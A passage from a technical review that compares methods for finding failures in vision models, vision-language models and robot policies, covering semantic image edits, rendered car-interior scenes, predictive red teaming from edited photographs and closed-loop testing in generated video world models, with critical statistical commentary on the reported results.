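| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Lighting | 29.1% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Traffic light pole | 26.7% |
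| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Lighting and traffic light pole | 51.3% |
| Detect large rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| Detect large rocks on Mars | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

The difference between green and blue is the most convincing result here. The same editor recoloured the same vehicles both times, so the editor's general flaws should affect both colours equally. One possible explanation is that the network associates green ahead of the car with a green traffic light. An engineer could test this, for example, by recolouring other objects green.

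The evidence is mixed for Mozumder and colleagues' conclusion that combining features makes the model more vulnerable. If lighting and traffic light poles caused failures independently, editing both would cause failures in about 48 per cent of images, close to the 51 per cent they observed. Green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general.

Replacing the whole background had a much larger effect than changing any single feature. For three of the requirements, the driving network passed only 9.7 to 36.3 per cent of the tests with a replaced background, but it did far better when the edit changed only the natural or only the man-made parts. Replacing the whole background changes many things at once. It may also make the image look less like the simulator images the network was trained on, so some failures may come from the change of style.

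On average, the tested models failed on 16.3 per cent of the edited images. This average excludes several combinations of requirement and feature that produced no failures, so it overstates how often edits caused failures.

An edit can also break the condition it was meant to preserve, for instance by removing the vehicle ahead. In automatic checks, 93.4 per cent of all images and 91.3 per cent of driving images still met the condition. The other 9 per cent or so of driving images may include errors by the checking programs, which are only about 95 per cent accurate on such images. Broken conditions could still account for part of a failure rate of 10 or 11 per cent, but they are less likely to explain a rate of 40 per cent.

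### Searching scenes inside a car

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) also searches over features that people can name, but renders its images in 3D. Its method, ISU-Test, checks whether a vision-language model can describe the inside of a car. Each scene has 19 settings, including the driver's build and expression, the seat belt, the lighting, the luggage and the direction a baby seat faces.

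The ISU-Test researchers also tried generative editors, hoping for more realistic pictures. In early experiments, the editors moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera from the front to the side, which can change the correct answers. Mozumder and colleagues had less trouble with this partly because their tests depend on one condition at a time, whereas an ISU-Test scene comes with twelve questions. If an edit preserved each correct answer 93.4 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all twelve would stay correct in only 44 per cent of images.

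The search again uses a genetic algorithm, but on the settings themselves. It changes individual settings, swaps settings between scenes and corrects impossible combinations, such as a suitcase and a child in the same place. It favours scenes that produce wrong answers. It also favours scenes that differ from earlier ones, so that it does not keep finding the same failure.

A scene's score is the total weight of the questions the model answers correctly. Eight questions, including those about the seat belt and the baby, have a weight of 0.10 each. The other four, about the driver's gender and expression and about a cola bottle and can, have a weight of 0.05 each. A model that answers every question correctly scores 1.

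At the strictest failure threshold, 1.0, a single wrong answer is enough for a failure, even if the model has only overlooked a cola can. At 0.8, the wrong answers have to make up about a fifth of the total weight, which is equivalent to two of the more important questions. Each cell lists the failure rate in the search, then in randomly chosen scenes:

| Threshold | GPT-5-Chat | Gemini 2.5 Flash | BMW prototype |
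|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88.2% / 71.7% | 60.0% / 38.2% | 66.5% / 37.2% |
| 0.9 | 46.5% / 18.7% | 29.7% / 4.2% | 32.7% / 12.2% |
| 0.8 | 10.5% / 1.8% | 15.2% / 1.5% | 20.8% / 5.7% |
| 0.7 | 3.8% / 0% | 1.7% / 0% | 5.0% / 0.2% |

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these figures do not describe the best current systems. They still help show what the search contributes.

Random scenes alone made GPT-5-Chat fail in 72 per cent of tests, so most of its 88 per cent failure rate does not come from the search. Each test has twelve questions, which gives the model twelve chances to make a mistake. If every question were equally hard and the errors were independent, an error rate of 10 per cent per question would produce the 72 per cent figure. The search raises the equivalent error rate to about 16 per cent. GPT-5-Chat's most common mistake was to describe a happy driver as serious.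 This lowers its score by only 0.05, so many of its failures would not count as failures at lower thresholds.

The search matters much more for serious failures. At a threshold of 0.8, it made GPT-5-Chat fail about six times as often as random scenes did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about ten times as often. A typical search of about 600 scenes found roughly 64 serious failures for GPT-5-Chat, compared with 10 from a slightly smaller number of random scenes. Sorokin and Friedl also tested Moondream2, a small open model that made at least one mistake in every scene. At the strictest threshold, the search could not improve on random scenes because the model already failed on all of them.

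Testing random scenes also revealed a wide variety of failures. When Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failing images by appearance, random testing and the search both found failures in every group for the three public models. The search's failures were spread more evenly across the groups for four of the five models, including BMW's two prototypes. These groups reflect what the scenes looked like more than why the models failed.

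In a second task, the models described the scene. The search produced more varied failures than random scenes did, covering 86 per cent of the groups for Gemini 2.5 Flash compared with 24 per cent. But a description could fail because it differed too much from a reference text, so the question-answering results are a better measure of mistakes. One description counted as a failure partly because it did not mention the driver's gender, which the model had not been explicitly asked for.

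Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt 53 of the rendered scenes in a real car to find out how well the renderings matched reality. The lighter of BMW's two prototypes was either right on both the rendered and real versions or wrong on both for 89 per cent of individual answers. This figure includes the questions it answered correctly both times, so it doesn't show what share of the failures recurred in the real car.

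With vision-language models, a tester can also keep the image fixed and search for difficult questions. *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write questions that another would answer wrongly, mostly by rewording questions or adding conditions to them. After four rounds of training, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on the generated questions fell from 86.6 to 65.5 per cent. Such failures may come from the question's wording or the model's reasoning, so they are weaker evidence that the model misread the image.

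### Choosing between the approaches

The approaches differ most in how much access they need to the tested model. HyNeA requires the model's gradients, so it can't test commercial models that return only text. The others can work with outputs alone.

| | Latent search | Guided diffusion | Worded edits | Rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SINVAD, Mimicry, GIFTbench | HyNeA | SeFaR | ISU-Test |
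| Access needed | outputs | gradients | outputs | outputs |
| Cost per failure | 280 to 2,500 model runs or more | 6 to 30 model runs | about 6 edited images on average | for GPT-5-Chat, about 1 scene at a threshold of 1.0 and 26 at 0.7 |
| Source of variety | different starting images | different starting images and target answers | features in the tree, plus any the comparison discovers | combinations of 19 settings |
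| Result | an image, or a pair of classes that the model confuses | an image | a named feature with a failure rate | an image with a full list of its settings |

The effort each method needs to find a failure is not directly comparable. A latent search or HyNeA keeps working on one image until the model fails on it, whereas SeFaR makes a fixed number of edits and counts the failures. SeFaR needs few images per failure when the model has a real weakness, such as green vehicles, and many when it does not. It needed about 42 images per failure for dust storms on Mars. Mozumder and colleagues give no running times, so we don't know how long the editing and comparison steps take.

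HyNeA's ImageNet results varied more in appearance than those of Mimicry or GIFTbench, but images that look different can still expose the same weakness in the classifier. SeFaR groups failures by the change that produced them, which gives an engineer something to repair. However, it can only start from features that someone has listed, although the comparison step can add more specific ones. HyNeA doesn't need a list, so it may find failures that nobody would have thought to describe.

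A developer with full access to the model could reasonably use HyNeA to find failures, then describe what the images have in common and use SeFaR to test that description. Neither paper tests this combination. A developer who can only send images to a model and read its answers could start with SeFaR or ISU-Test.

Of the four main methods, only ISU-Test has a proper random baseline. The failure rate on its random scenes shows how hard the scenes are without any search, and the difference between that rate and the rate with search is the search's contribution. The random rate is not the failure rate in ordinary cars, because the testers chose the possible settings without matching how often each occurs on the road. For example, if every yes-or-no setting is equally likely to be on or off, half of the drivers have no seat belt on.

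HyNeA and SeFaR both start with images that the model handles correctly, so the failure rate before any change is zero. This excludes failures that random images would have revealed. It also does not show how many of the later failures come from flaws in the generator. To measure this, a tester could run each image through the generator or editor without asking for any meaningful change, then count how often the model's answer changes. Kang and colleagues did this with their autoencoders and found that passing images through the large one lowered the classifier's accuracy by eight percentage points.

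## Can edited photographs predict where a robot will fail?

SeFaR can mark a model's response to an edited image right or wrong because each test comes with a rule, such as not accelerating towards a close vehicle. A robot arm's attempt to pick up a toy is harder to mark because many different movements would work, and nobody knows whether a particular one will until the robot tries it. Testing the arm in every kind of light and on every kind of table takes a lot of time on expensive hardware.

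*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) aims to avoid most of these trials. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The predictive version forecasts how much a change in the surroundings will lower a robot's success rate, without running the robot in those surroundings. The forecast can be a ranking of changes from most to least harmful, or a success rate for each one.

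Such effects are hard to guess. The robot in this study had learned from more than 3,000 recorded grasps, with objects in many positions on a table. Changing the table's height cut its success rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent, while a person standing close by made little difference. An engineer might have expected the robot to cope with a table a few centimetres higher or lower and to struggle with a person nearby.

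### From an edited image to a success rate

The method, called RoboART, starts with photographs that the robot's cameras took at the beginning of ordinary runs. It has five steps:

1. Choose the changes to test, such as blue light, a red table or a laptop among the objects.
2. Give each photograph to an image-editing model, Imagen 3, with a written instruction for one change, and generate four edited versions.
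3. Ask a vision-language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, whether any of the four shows the change accurately. Keep the best one, or discard the photograph if none does.
4. Feed each edited image to the robot's policy and calculate an anomaly score, which measures how unfamiliar the image is to that policy.
5. Count the share of edited images that score above a threshold. The predicted success rate is 1 minus this share.

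Editing by instruction can add a candle or recolour a table, but changing the table's height needs a workaround. Majumdar and colleagues imitated a height change by zooming in on the table in the image. Their published instruction for this change also recolours the mat on the table, so the edited image may look unfamiliar because of the mat's new colour rather than the table's height.

The anomaly score uses the policy's embedding, a list of numbers inside the network that summarises what the robot senses before it chooses a movement. If φ(o) is the embedding of an edited image and φ(n) is that of an ordinary training image, the distance between them is

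1 − φ(o)·φ(n) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(n)‖)

This distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The score is the average distance from the edited image to its k nearest training images, with k set to 5 for one policy and 10 for the other.

The embedding comes from the policy under test, so a change that the policy ignores should barely affect the score. This is the main reason to expect the score to predict failure and not just novelty. It also means the same edited images can produce different forecasts for different policies.

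### How the threshold is set

Because the robot sometimes fails in ordinary conditions too, RoboART sets the threshold, τ, so that the share of ordinary images scoring above it roughly matches the failure rate in those conditions. It chooses τ with conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting cut-offs from a sample. The program takes n ordinary images that the policy did not train on, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and sets τ to the score in position (n + 1) × R, rounded up, where R is the robot's success rate in ordinary conditions.

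With 70 images and a success rate of 0.65, the position is 71 × 0.65 = 46.15, which rounds up to 47. The threshold is the 47th lowest score, and 23 of the 70 images score above it. If 60 of 100 blue-light images scored above the threshold, RoboART would predict a success rate of 40 per cent in blue light.

Conformal prediction guarantees that a new ordinary image has at most a 35 per cent chance of exceeding this threshold, but the guarantee doesn't cover images from changed conditions. Any score would produce the match in ordinary conditions, so the match is not evidence for the method. Even random scores would flag about a third of ordinary images, and they would predict roughly 65 per cent success in every condition.

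### More than 500 grasps

Majumdar and colleagues tested the forecasts on a robot with one camera overhead and another on its wrist. They used two policies that generate movements with a diffusion model. The plain diffusion policy generates every movement this way, while the hybrid policy leaves long reaches to a conventional motion planner. Each succeeded in about 65 per cent of 30 ordinary runs.

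The researchers tested twelve changed conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table, four added objects (two trash cans, a laptop and a candle), a person close to the table, and a different table height. Each policy made at least 20 attempts in each condition, and RoboART made its forecasts from 100 edited images per condition. In a separate check, the researchers replaced the edited images with about 20 real ones from each condition.

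| Forecast based on | Measure | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited images | Rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited images | Average gap from measured success | 10 points | 19 points |
| Real images | Rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real images | Average gap from measured success | 20 points | 21 points |

A rank correlation of 1 means the forecast ranks the conditions in exactly the right order, and 0 means it is no better than chance. For the hybrid policy, RoboART correctly predicted mild effects from the objects and the person, moderate effects from coloured light and tables, and a severe effect from the table height. It also predicted that blue light and the height change would harm the diffusion policy more than the hybrid one, which suggests that the policy's own embedding contains useful information.

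Majumdar and colleagues describe a gap of 19 points as roughly within the noise of a success rate measured over 20 attempts. That is generous, because one such measurement can easily be wrong by 20 points, but the average error over twelve should be smaller. A perfect forecast would miss by at most about 9 points on average, so the hybrid policy's result is close to the best possible and the diffusion policy's gap is about twice as large as noise would explain.

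The correlations also make the ranking look more certain than it is. With twelve conditions, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.9. Several conditions, such as the three colours of light, are also nearly identical.

The results depend on k and on how many training images the program searches for near neighbours. Across the combinations Majumdar and colleagues tried, the hybrid policy's correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 and its average gap from 10 to 23 points. The settings behind the main result gave the smallest gap, and the researchers do not say whether they fixed those settings before seeing the hardware results. They also do not compare RoboART with a simpler forecast, such as a ranking by experienced engineers.

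### Collecting data in the worst conditions

Predicting where a robot will fail can help a developer decide what data to record next. Majumdar and colleagues took the three conditions that RoboART rated worst for the hybrid policy (blue light, the changed table height and a blue table) and recorded about 100 new grasps in each, which took around an hour per condition. They then trained the policy further on a mix of 80% old data and 20% new.

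Success rose by a factor of two to seven in the three conditions, and by a factor of two to five with the other colours of light and table, for which the researchers had recorded no new data. It also improved in ordinary conditions. The multiples look large partly because the starting rates were low. For example, a rise from 10 to 70 per cent is a sevenfold gain. The researchers made no comparison with 300 new grasps from conditions chosen some other way, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the forecast.

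Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*. Majumdar is a co-author, so this is not a fully independent check. They trained policies on different amounts of data for pairs of factors, such as lighting and table texture, and extrapolated to find the pair for which more data would help most. One version used measured success rates. Another, which took less work, used only the similarity between the policy's embeddings of training images and of real starting images from the target conditions, so it tested the score without edited images.

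In three simulated tasks with 20 extra demonstrations, policies trained on data chosen by embedding similarity succeeded 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 61 per cent when measured success rates guided the choice and 53 per cent when the researchers divided the demonstrations equally among all factors. With 100 extra demonstrations, the figures were 67, 69 and 64 per cent, so the advantage of embedding similarity over an equal split shrank from 10 percentage points to 3.

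The version based on embedding similarity could also be erratic. In a task where the robot pulls a cube with a tool, the final success rate fell from 73.5 to 41.7 per cent when each image was compared with its five nearest neighbours instead of only the nearest one. An equal split gave 57.7 per cent. On a real robot, embedding similarity picked the same pair of factors as measured success in two tasks out of three. In the third, it ranked the two candidate pairs in the wrong order.

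### Unfamiliar images and wrong actions

A high anomaly score does not always mean failure, because a policy can handle an unfamiliar table well. The policy can also fail without a high score. For example, if lowering the table barely changes the image's embedding, the score stays low and RoboART predicts success, but the real gripper misses the object.

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this "anomaly-to-failure gap", and their check with real images was meant to measure it. The hybrid policy's average gap doubled to 20 points with real photographs, which suggests that flaws in the editing were not the main source of error. The researchers point out that they had only a fifth as many real images as edited ones. But sampling noise would explain a gap of about 13 points at most, so part of the gap probably comes from the score itself. Errors that happened to cancel may partly explain the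 better result with edited images.

For the diffusion policy, the usual threshold in this check flagged most of the images from the changed conditions, so they also had to recalculate it as if the ordinary success rate were 80 per cent instead of 65. A tester with no hardware results would not know whether flagging most images was a mistake or a correct warning.

The forecasts were compared only with the total success rate in each condition, so it is unclear whether the flagged images came from the attempts that failed. Research on failure detectors, which monitor a robot while it works, provides evidence on individual attempts. *SAFE* (2025) argues against treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure, because general-purpose robot models still succeed in 30 to 60 per cent of attempts at tasks they were not trained on.

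In SAFE's simulated tests on unseen tasks, a nearest-neighbour distance like RoboART's scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Small networks trained on past successes and failures to detect failures did only slightly better, at 77 to 78 per cent. However, SAFE's distance had two advantages over RoboART's, because it used examples of earlier failures and followed each attempt as it unfolded.

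False alarms can be very common. In one sorting task in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), a detector that looked only for unfamiliar observations caught 92 per cent of the failed attempts but also flagged 74 per cent of the successful ones. When the researchers combined it with a measure of how uncertain the policy was about its next actions, it caught 75 per cent of the failures and flagged 43 per cent of the successes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) instead combines embedding distance with a check of whether the policy's successive plans agree. RoboART could also measure the policy's uncertainty on an edited image, because the robot doesn't have to move.

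Thresholds don't always transfer to new surroundings either. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) found that thresholds set on successful ordinary runs worked well in simulation, but detectors on physical robots benefited from thresholds fitted to each environment. Fitting them requires successful runs in the new environment, which predictive methods are meant to avoid.

Unfamiliarity may also be a poor predictor of failure when all the conditions are fairly familiar. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested a low-cost arm with a ball in ten positions. After 12 training demonstrations, the arm tended to do worse at positions further from any training example (a correlation of −0.53). After 200, every position had an example within about 10 millimetres, and the relationship had disappeared (+0.15). The study measured physical distance, not distance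 between embeddings, and ten positions are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Separate cameras and a single moment

Imagen 3 edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added trash can may have a different shape or position in each. Real cameras would not produce this mismatch, which could itself raise the anomaly score. The vision-language model checks one camera's images at a time, so it cannot detect the mismatch. Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing a three-dimensional model of the scene instead, then rendering both views from it.

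The edits also differ from the real conditions. Edits for coloured light tint the image but leave the shadows unchanged. The instructions for adding objects prohibit covering anything on the mat, but the real trash cans, laptop and candle partly hid other objects. The method cannot test changes that a camera cannot record, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

A larger limitation is that RoboART examines only the start of each run. The robot then has up to 30 seconds to complete the grasp, and it plans a new movement from new images every second. If an unfamiliar table raised the chance of a fatal mistake from 2 to 4 per cent in each second, the success rate over 30 seconds would fall from 55 to 29 per cent. This could happen without any image looking much stranger than the first.

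Majumdar and colleagues propose editing images from several moments in each run. This would include close-up views of the objects, but the images would still come from runs in ordinary conditions, so they would not show the positions that the robot reaches through its own mistakes when conditions change. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a way to generate those views. A video model generates the other camera views from one edited overhead image, then predicts how the views will change as the robot moves.

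## Can a robot be stress tested inside a generated video?

RoboART forecasts failure from the first image of an attempt. A world model can also generate the rest of the attempt, so a tester can watch the policy grasp, drop or push an object that exists only in the video. Such a test is closed-loop, like the taxiing tests in X-Plane.

Conventional simulators can also do this for robot arms, but someone has to model every object, and cloth and other soft materials are hard to simulate. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives these difficulties as a main reason roboticists increasingly use video models. It also warns that video models hallucinate, showing objects that appear, vanish or change shape in ways that violate physics.

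### How the loop works

A test starts with one set of camera images, real or edited, and a written instruction to the robot. It then goes as follows:

1. The policy receives the images and the instruction and chooses its next movements.
2. The world model receives the recent images and those movements, and predicts the next frames.
3. The policy receives the predicted frames and chooses again.
4. After a fixed time, a person or a vision-language model watches the video and decides whether the robot completed the task.

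Some studies skip the third step. They run the policy on a real robot or in a conventional simulator, record the robot's movements, and give them to the world model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of prediction from closed-loop interaction. Such a replay shows whether the world model predicts the effects of movements correctly, but not how the policy would react to generated images. The recorded movements can also reveal the result, for example when the robot reaches for the same object again after missing it. Testers also can't use a replay for conditions in which nobody has run the policy.

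### Two scores for a world model

To check a world model, researchers run several policies in the generated video and in reality, then compare each policy's two success rates. The Pearson correlation measures how closely these pairs of rates follow a straight line. It is 1 when all the pairs lie on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. If the world model puts two policies in the right order, the violation is zero. If it puts them in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The MMRV is the average, over all policies, of each one's largest violation, so lower is better. Here is an invented example:

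| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 0 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 0.05 |
| C | 45% | 25% | 0.05 |

The MMRV is 0.10 / 3, or about 0.03, and the Pearson correlation is 0.91. Swapping B and C has little effect on the scores because the two are almost equally good. Neither score reflects the larger fault, that every prediction is 20 to 30 points too low. If each predicted rate were exactly half the real one, both scores would be perfect. A developer choosing between policies can accept this, but a stress tester needs to know whether a particular failure would really happen.

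### Gemini Robotics policies in Veo

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, which tests both uses. The team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings so that it could predict frames from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. The robot was ALOHA 2, a pair of arms with four cameras. Veo generated all four views as tiles of a single picture, which helps keep them consistent. Each attempt lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or a failure.

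The team first tested eight versions of a policy in ordinary scenes, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typos or were in another language. Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were consistently too low.

For unfamiliar scenes, the team edited one of four things into the starting images:

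- a red, green or blue cloth in the background;
- a soft toy 3 to 4 inches long;
- a soft toy 10 to 12 inches long;
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, such as a teacup or a toy jeep.

The team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects as closely as it could. In all, the study used more than 1,600 attempts on real robots. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, Veo predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar objects the most. The real tests largely agreed, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. (Since the MMRV is above zero, Veo must have tied or misordered at least one pair of conditions.)

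The correlation of 0.86 is encouraging, but it could be due to chance because it is based on only four kinds of change. Under the usual normal approximation, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.6 to almost 1.

The team also compared five policies under each kind of change. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly for the cloth and for both sizes of toy. The comparison was less informative for the unfamiliar objects, because every policy did badly and there was little difference between them to detect.

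The videos also showed why the policy failed, which an anomaly score cannot do. Many failures with unfamiliar objects happened because the robot reached for a familiar one instead. In one scene, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana.

### Looking for dangerous behaviour

The Gemini Robotics team then used Veo for red teaming, the closest any of this work comes to true stress testing. The team wanted cases where the danger depends on how the robot carries out a reasonable request. A filter can reject plainly dangerous commands, such as one to pour bleach on an electronic device, without running the policy.

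It generated pairs of scenes and requests, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to discard unsuitable ones. A pair had to meet three conditions:

- The scene contains a hazard, such as a sharp knife or a full glass.
- Working out what is safe requires both the image and the request.
- The situation is ambiguous about which object to take, where to put it or how to hold it, or a person is close enough to be hurt.

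The study describes two unsafe results in detail. When the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!", it moved its gripper to the block and touched a person's hand. When it was told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved the same way.

So a generated video can reveal a real danger before anyone puts a hand near the robot. The study does not show how often this happens, because it omits the number of scenes the team tried, the number of runs that looked unsafe, and the number the team tried to reproduce. Even if the team tried to reproduce only these two cases, two successes out of two are compatible with a true rate as low as 16 per cent. The study also reports no hardware tests of scenes that looked safe in the video, so it provides no estimate of how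 many dangers Veo missed.

The method also differs from adaptive stress testing because the result of one run did not affect the choice of the next scene. The language model selected scenes that seemed likely to cause trouble, and the policy then ran in them. No score measured how close the harmless runs had come to an accident.

### Longer runs and cheaper tests

Eight seconds is enough for a simple grasp, but the world model's mistakes can build up over longer tasks. One cause is that a video model normally trains on real frames but then has to continue from its own slightly faulty ones. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reduced this mismatch by including the model's own partly processed predictions in its training, along with real frames so that it still learned what each movement does.

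They then ran eight policies in closed loop for 30 seconds at a time, starting from images in RoboArena, a large benchmark of policies on real robot arms. The 4,186 runs took about 100 hours on H100 graphics processors, or 86 seconds per run. The policies' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard.

GPT-4o, a vision-language model, judged each run and gave it 0 to 5 points for progress. It looked for the world model's errors in the wrist camera's view, where they show up most, and gave the policy credit for what it had achieved before the video went wrong. With pass or fail marks, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922. Partial credit therefore helps with ranking, but it depends on GPT-4o telling the policy's mistakes from errors in the video, which is even more important in stress testing.

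Jeon and colleagues also edited 175 starting images to show eight extreme settings, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. They removed bad edits by hand, which left 746 images. Scores in these settings correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. The researchers take this as a sign that RoboWorld could help evaluate robots for such places before anyone sends them there.

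This conclusion is too strong, because they had no real tests from a mine tunnel or a spacecraft to compare with. If a mine tunnel halved every policy's success rate, the correlation would not change. The correlation would also be high if the edited background had no effect on the generated video.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model called HF-WM and reports similar agreement from replayed movements. Six policies had each attempted the same 90 sessions on real robots, which gave 540 evaluations, and another language model, GPT-5, judged the generated videos. The correlation was 0.983, the MMRV was 0.002, and the predicted success rates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real totals differed by one success.

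These correlations look more precise than they are. To find the uncertainty, statisticians convert a correlation r from n points into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). For HF-WM, z is 2.38 and the standard deviation is 0.58, so the 95 per cent interval for z runs from 1.25 to 3.51. Converted back, this gives a correlation between 0.85 and 0.998. The same calculation for RoboWorld's eight policies gives 0.94 to 0.998. Running each policy more often makes its success rate more precise, but only more policies would add points to the correlation.

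### Realistic video and correct outcomes

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which properties make a world model good at evaluating policies. Much of their evidence came from a competition with more than 100 teams. They sampled 324,000 short generated video segments. A complete attempt consisted of 20 to 30 segments, each continuing from the one before, so the total was about 11,000 to 16,000 attempts.

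People compared the generated attempts with real ones and scored them from 0 to 3. A video with the right outcome but distorted objects or unrealistic collisions scored 2, while a stable, convincing video with the wrong outcome scored 1.

The researchers concluded that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run matters more than looking realistic in the short term. The number of segments helps explain why. If each segment had a 1 per cent chance of an error that decided the outcome, 22 per cent of 25-segment attempts would contain at least one such error, though every frame could still look like a photograph.

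They used these findings to build their own world model, also called GigaWorld-1, and report a 14.9 per cent improvement over strong earlier models on their main measure of agreement with real outcomes. About half of the recordings in their benchmark came from policies that sometimes failed, whereas most robot datasets contain mainly successful demonstrations.

### Failures that look like successes

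A world model trained mainly on successful grasps has had many training examples of objects rising with the gripper and few of objects staying on the table. When the gripper misses, the model may still show the object rising.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers ran four policies on three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional simulator, with familiar and unfamiliar surface textures. Of the 240 attempts, 144 failed. They then replayed the recorded movements in their own world model, DreamTrue, and in an earlier one called Ctrl-World. People judged the videos without knowing which model had made them.

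| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (out of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (out of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Average error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Average bias | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |

Ctrl-World's bias was largest where the policies did worst. The line fitted to its results predicts a success rate of about 9 per cent for a policy that always fails, but 91 per cent for one that actually succeeds 90 per cent of the time. DreamTrue's bias is close to zero because its two kinds of error almost cancel, but it still misjudged 23 attempts.

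The drop from 12.9 to 7.1 points is between two different models, and DreamTrue's training data included recordings from RoboTwin, so the drop doesn't show how much DreamTrue's special training against false successes contributed. The reference was a simulator, so neither figure measures agreement with real robots.

A before-and-after test of DreamTrue gives better evidence about the training. Li and colleagues altered the end points of 160 recorded movements so that the robot might miss its target, and had people inspect the resulting videos. Objects responded implausibly to the robot in 48 per cent of the videos generated before the final stage of training and in 6 per cent of those generated afterwards.

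In that final stage, the model generated videos of similarly altered movements, and a second model scored them for visible defects. Reinforcement learning then trained the first model to produce videos with fewer defects. This does not require a recording of what would really have happened, because a cup hanging in the air after the gripper misses it is visibly wrong. But the researchers acknowledge that the second model's scores are based only on the images. If the gripper hides the cup, a plausible video with the wrong outcome can still score well.

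Tu and colleagues also trained HF-WM on altered movements, such as the gripper opening too soon. They used one reward for physical plausibility and another for following the commanded movements. With only the plausibility reward, the model tended to produce almost motionless scenes, which break no physical laws but do not show what the robot did.

They also tested earlier world models on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts by real robots. A separate network estimated the robot's movements from each generated video, and the researchers compared these estimates with the commanded movements. OSCAR was the most accurate of the earlier models on this measure, but its mismatch was 60 per cent larger for failed attempts than for successful ones. Cosmos 3, another earlier model, had almost the same mismatch for both. HF-WM's mismatch was smaller than OSCAR's and hardly differed between successes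 and failures.

Written instructions can worsen a world model's bias towards success. Tu and colleagues found that a generated video may follow the text instead of the robot's movements, so they gave the model the same neutral sentence for every robot task.

World models can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Veo's predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so a tester has to measure the direction of the bias for each model.

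### Why a search suffers more than a ranking

Suppose a world model shows a fraction m of all failures as successes and makes no other errors. A policy with a real success rate of s then appears to have a rate of

s + m(1 − s).

If m is 0.18, Ctrl-World's rate in the RoboTwin test, policies that really succeed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time appear to succeed 34, 59 and 84 per cent of the time. The policies are ranked correctly, and the Pearson correlation between the real and apparent success rates is exactly 1.

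Hidden failures are a bigger problem when searching for failures, because they are unlikely to be a random 18 per cent. If the model always shows a certain kind of missed grasp as a successful lift, extra runs will not reveal that kind of failure. The score also will not direct the search towards nearby scenes, since a run that should have failed looks like an ordinary success.

False failures cause a different problem, which grows as real failures become rarer. If a policy failed in 5 per cent of 1,000 attempts and DreamTrue had the same error rates as in the RoboTwin test, DreamTrue would correctly show about 46 of the 50 real failures. It would also show about 109 of the 950 successes as failures, so 70 per cent of the failures it showed would be false. If DreamTrue's error rates are similar for every policy, this barely affects the ranking, but an engineer investigating the failures would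 waste most of their time.

These figures are for attempts that were not selected for failure. A search looks for runs that end badly, whether the policy or the video caused the failure. In one of the Veo videos, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. If a certain arrangement on the table made such errors more likely, an optimiser could learn to produce that arrangement repeatedly. Katz and colleagues had a similar problem with artefacts at the ends of their generator's latent range.

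A defect detector could reject some of these videos. DreamTrue's detector agreed with people about object interactions in 83 per cent of test videos, which makes it useful for training, but a search could still exploit its many mistakes.

Tu and colleagues searched for successes instead of failures. At each decision, a policy proposed four sequences of movements, HF-WM predicted the result of each, and a scoring model chose the best. In a conventional simulator with 90 tasks, the success rate rose from 27.8 to 30.0 per cent. If the policy tried each task once, that is 27 successes instead of 25. The gain may have been small because the predictions were not accurate enough to guide the choice, or because the four proposals were too similar for the choice to matter.

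### What an adaptive search would need

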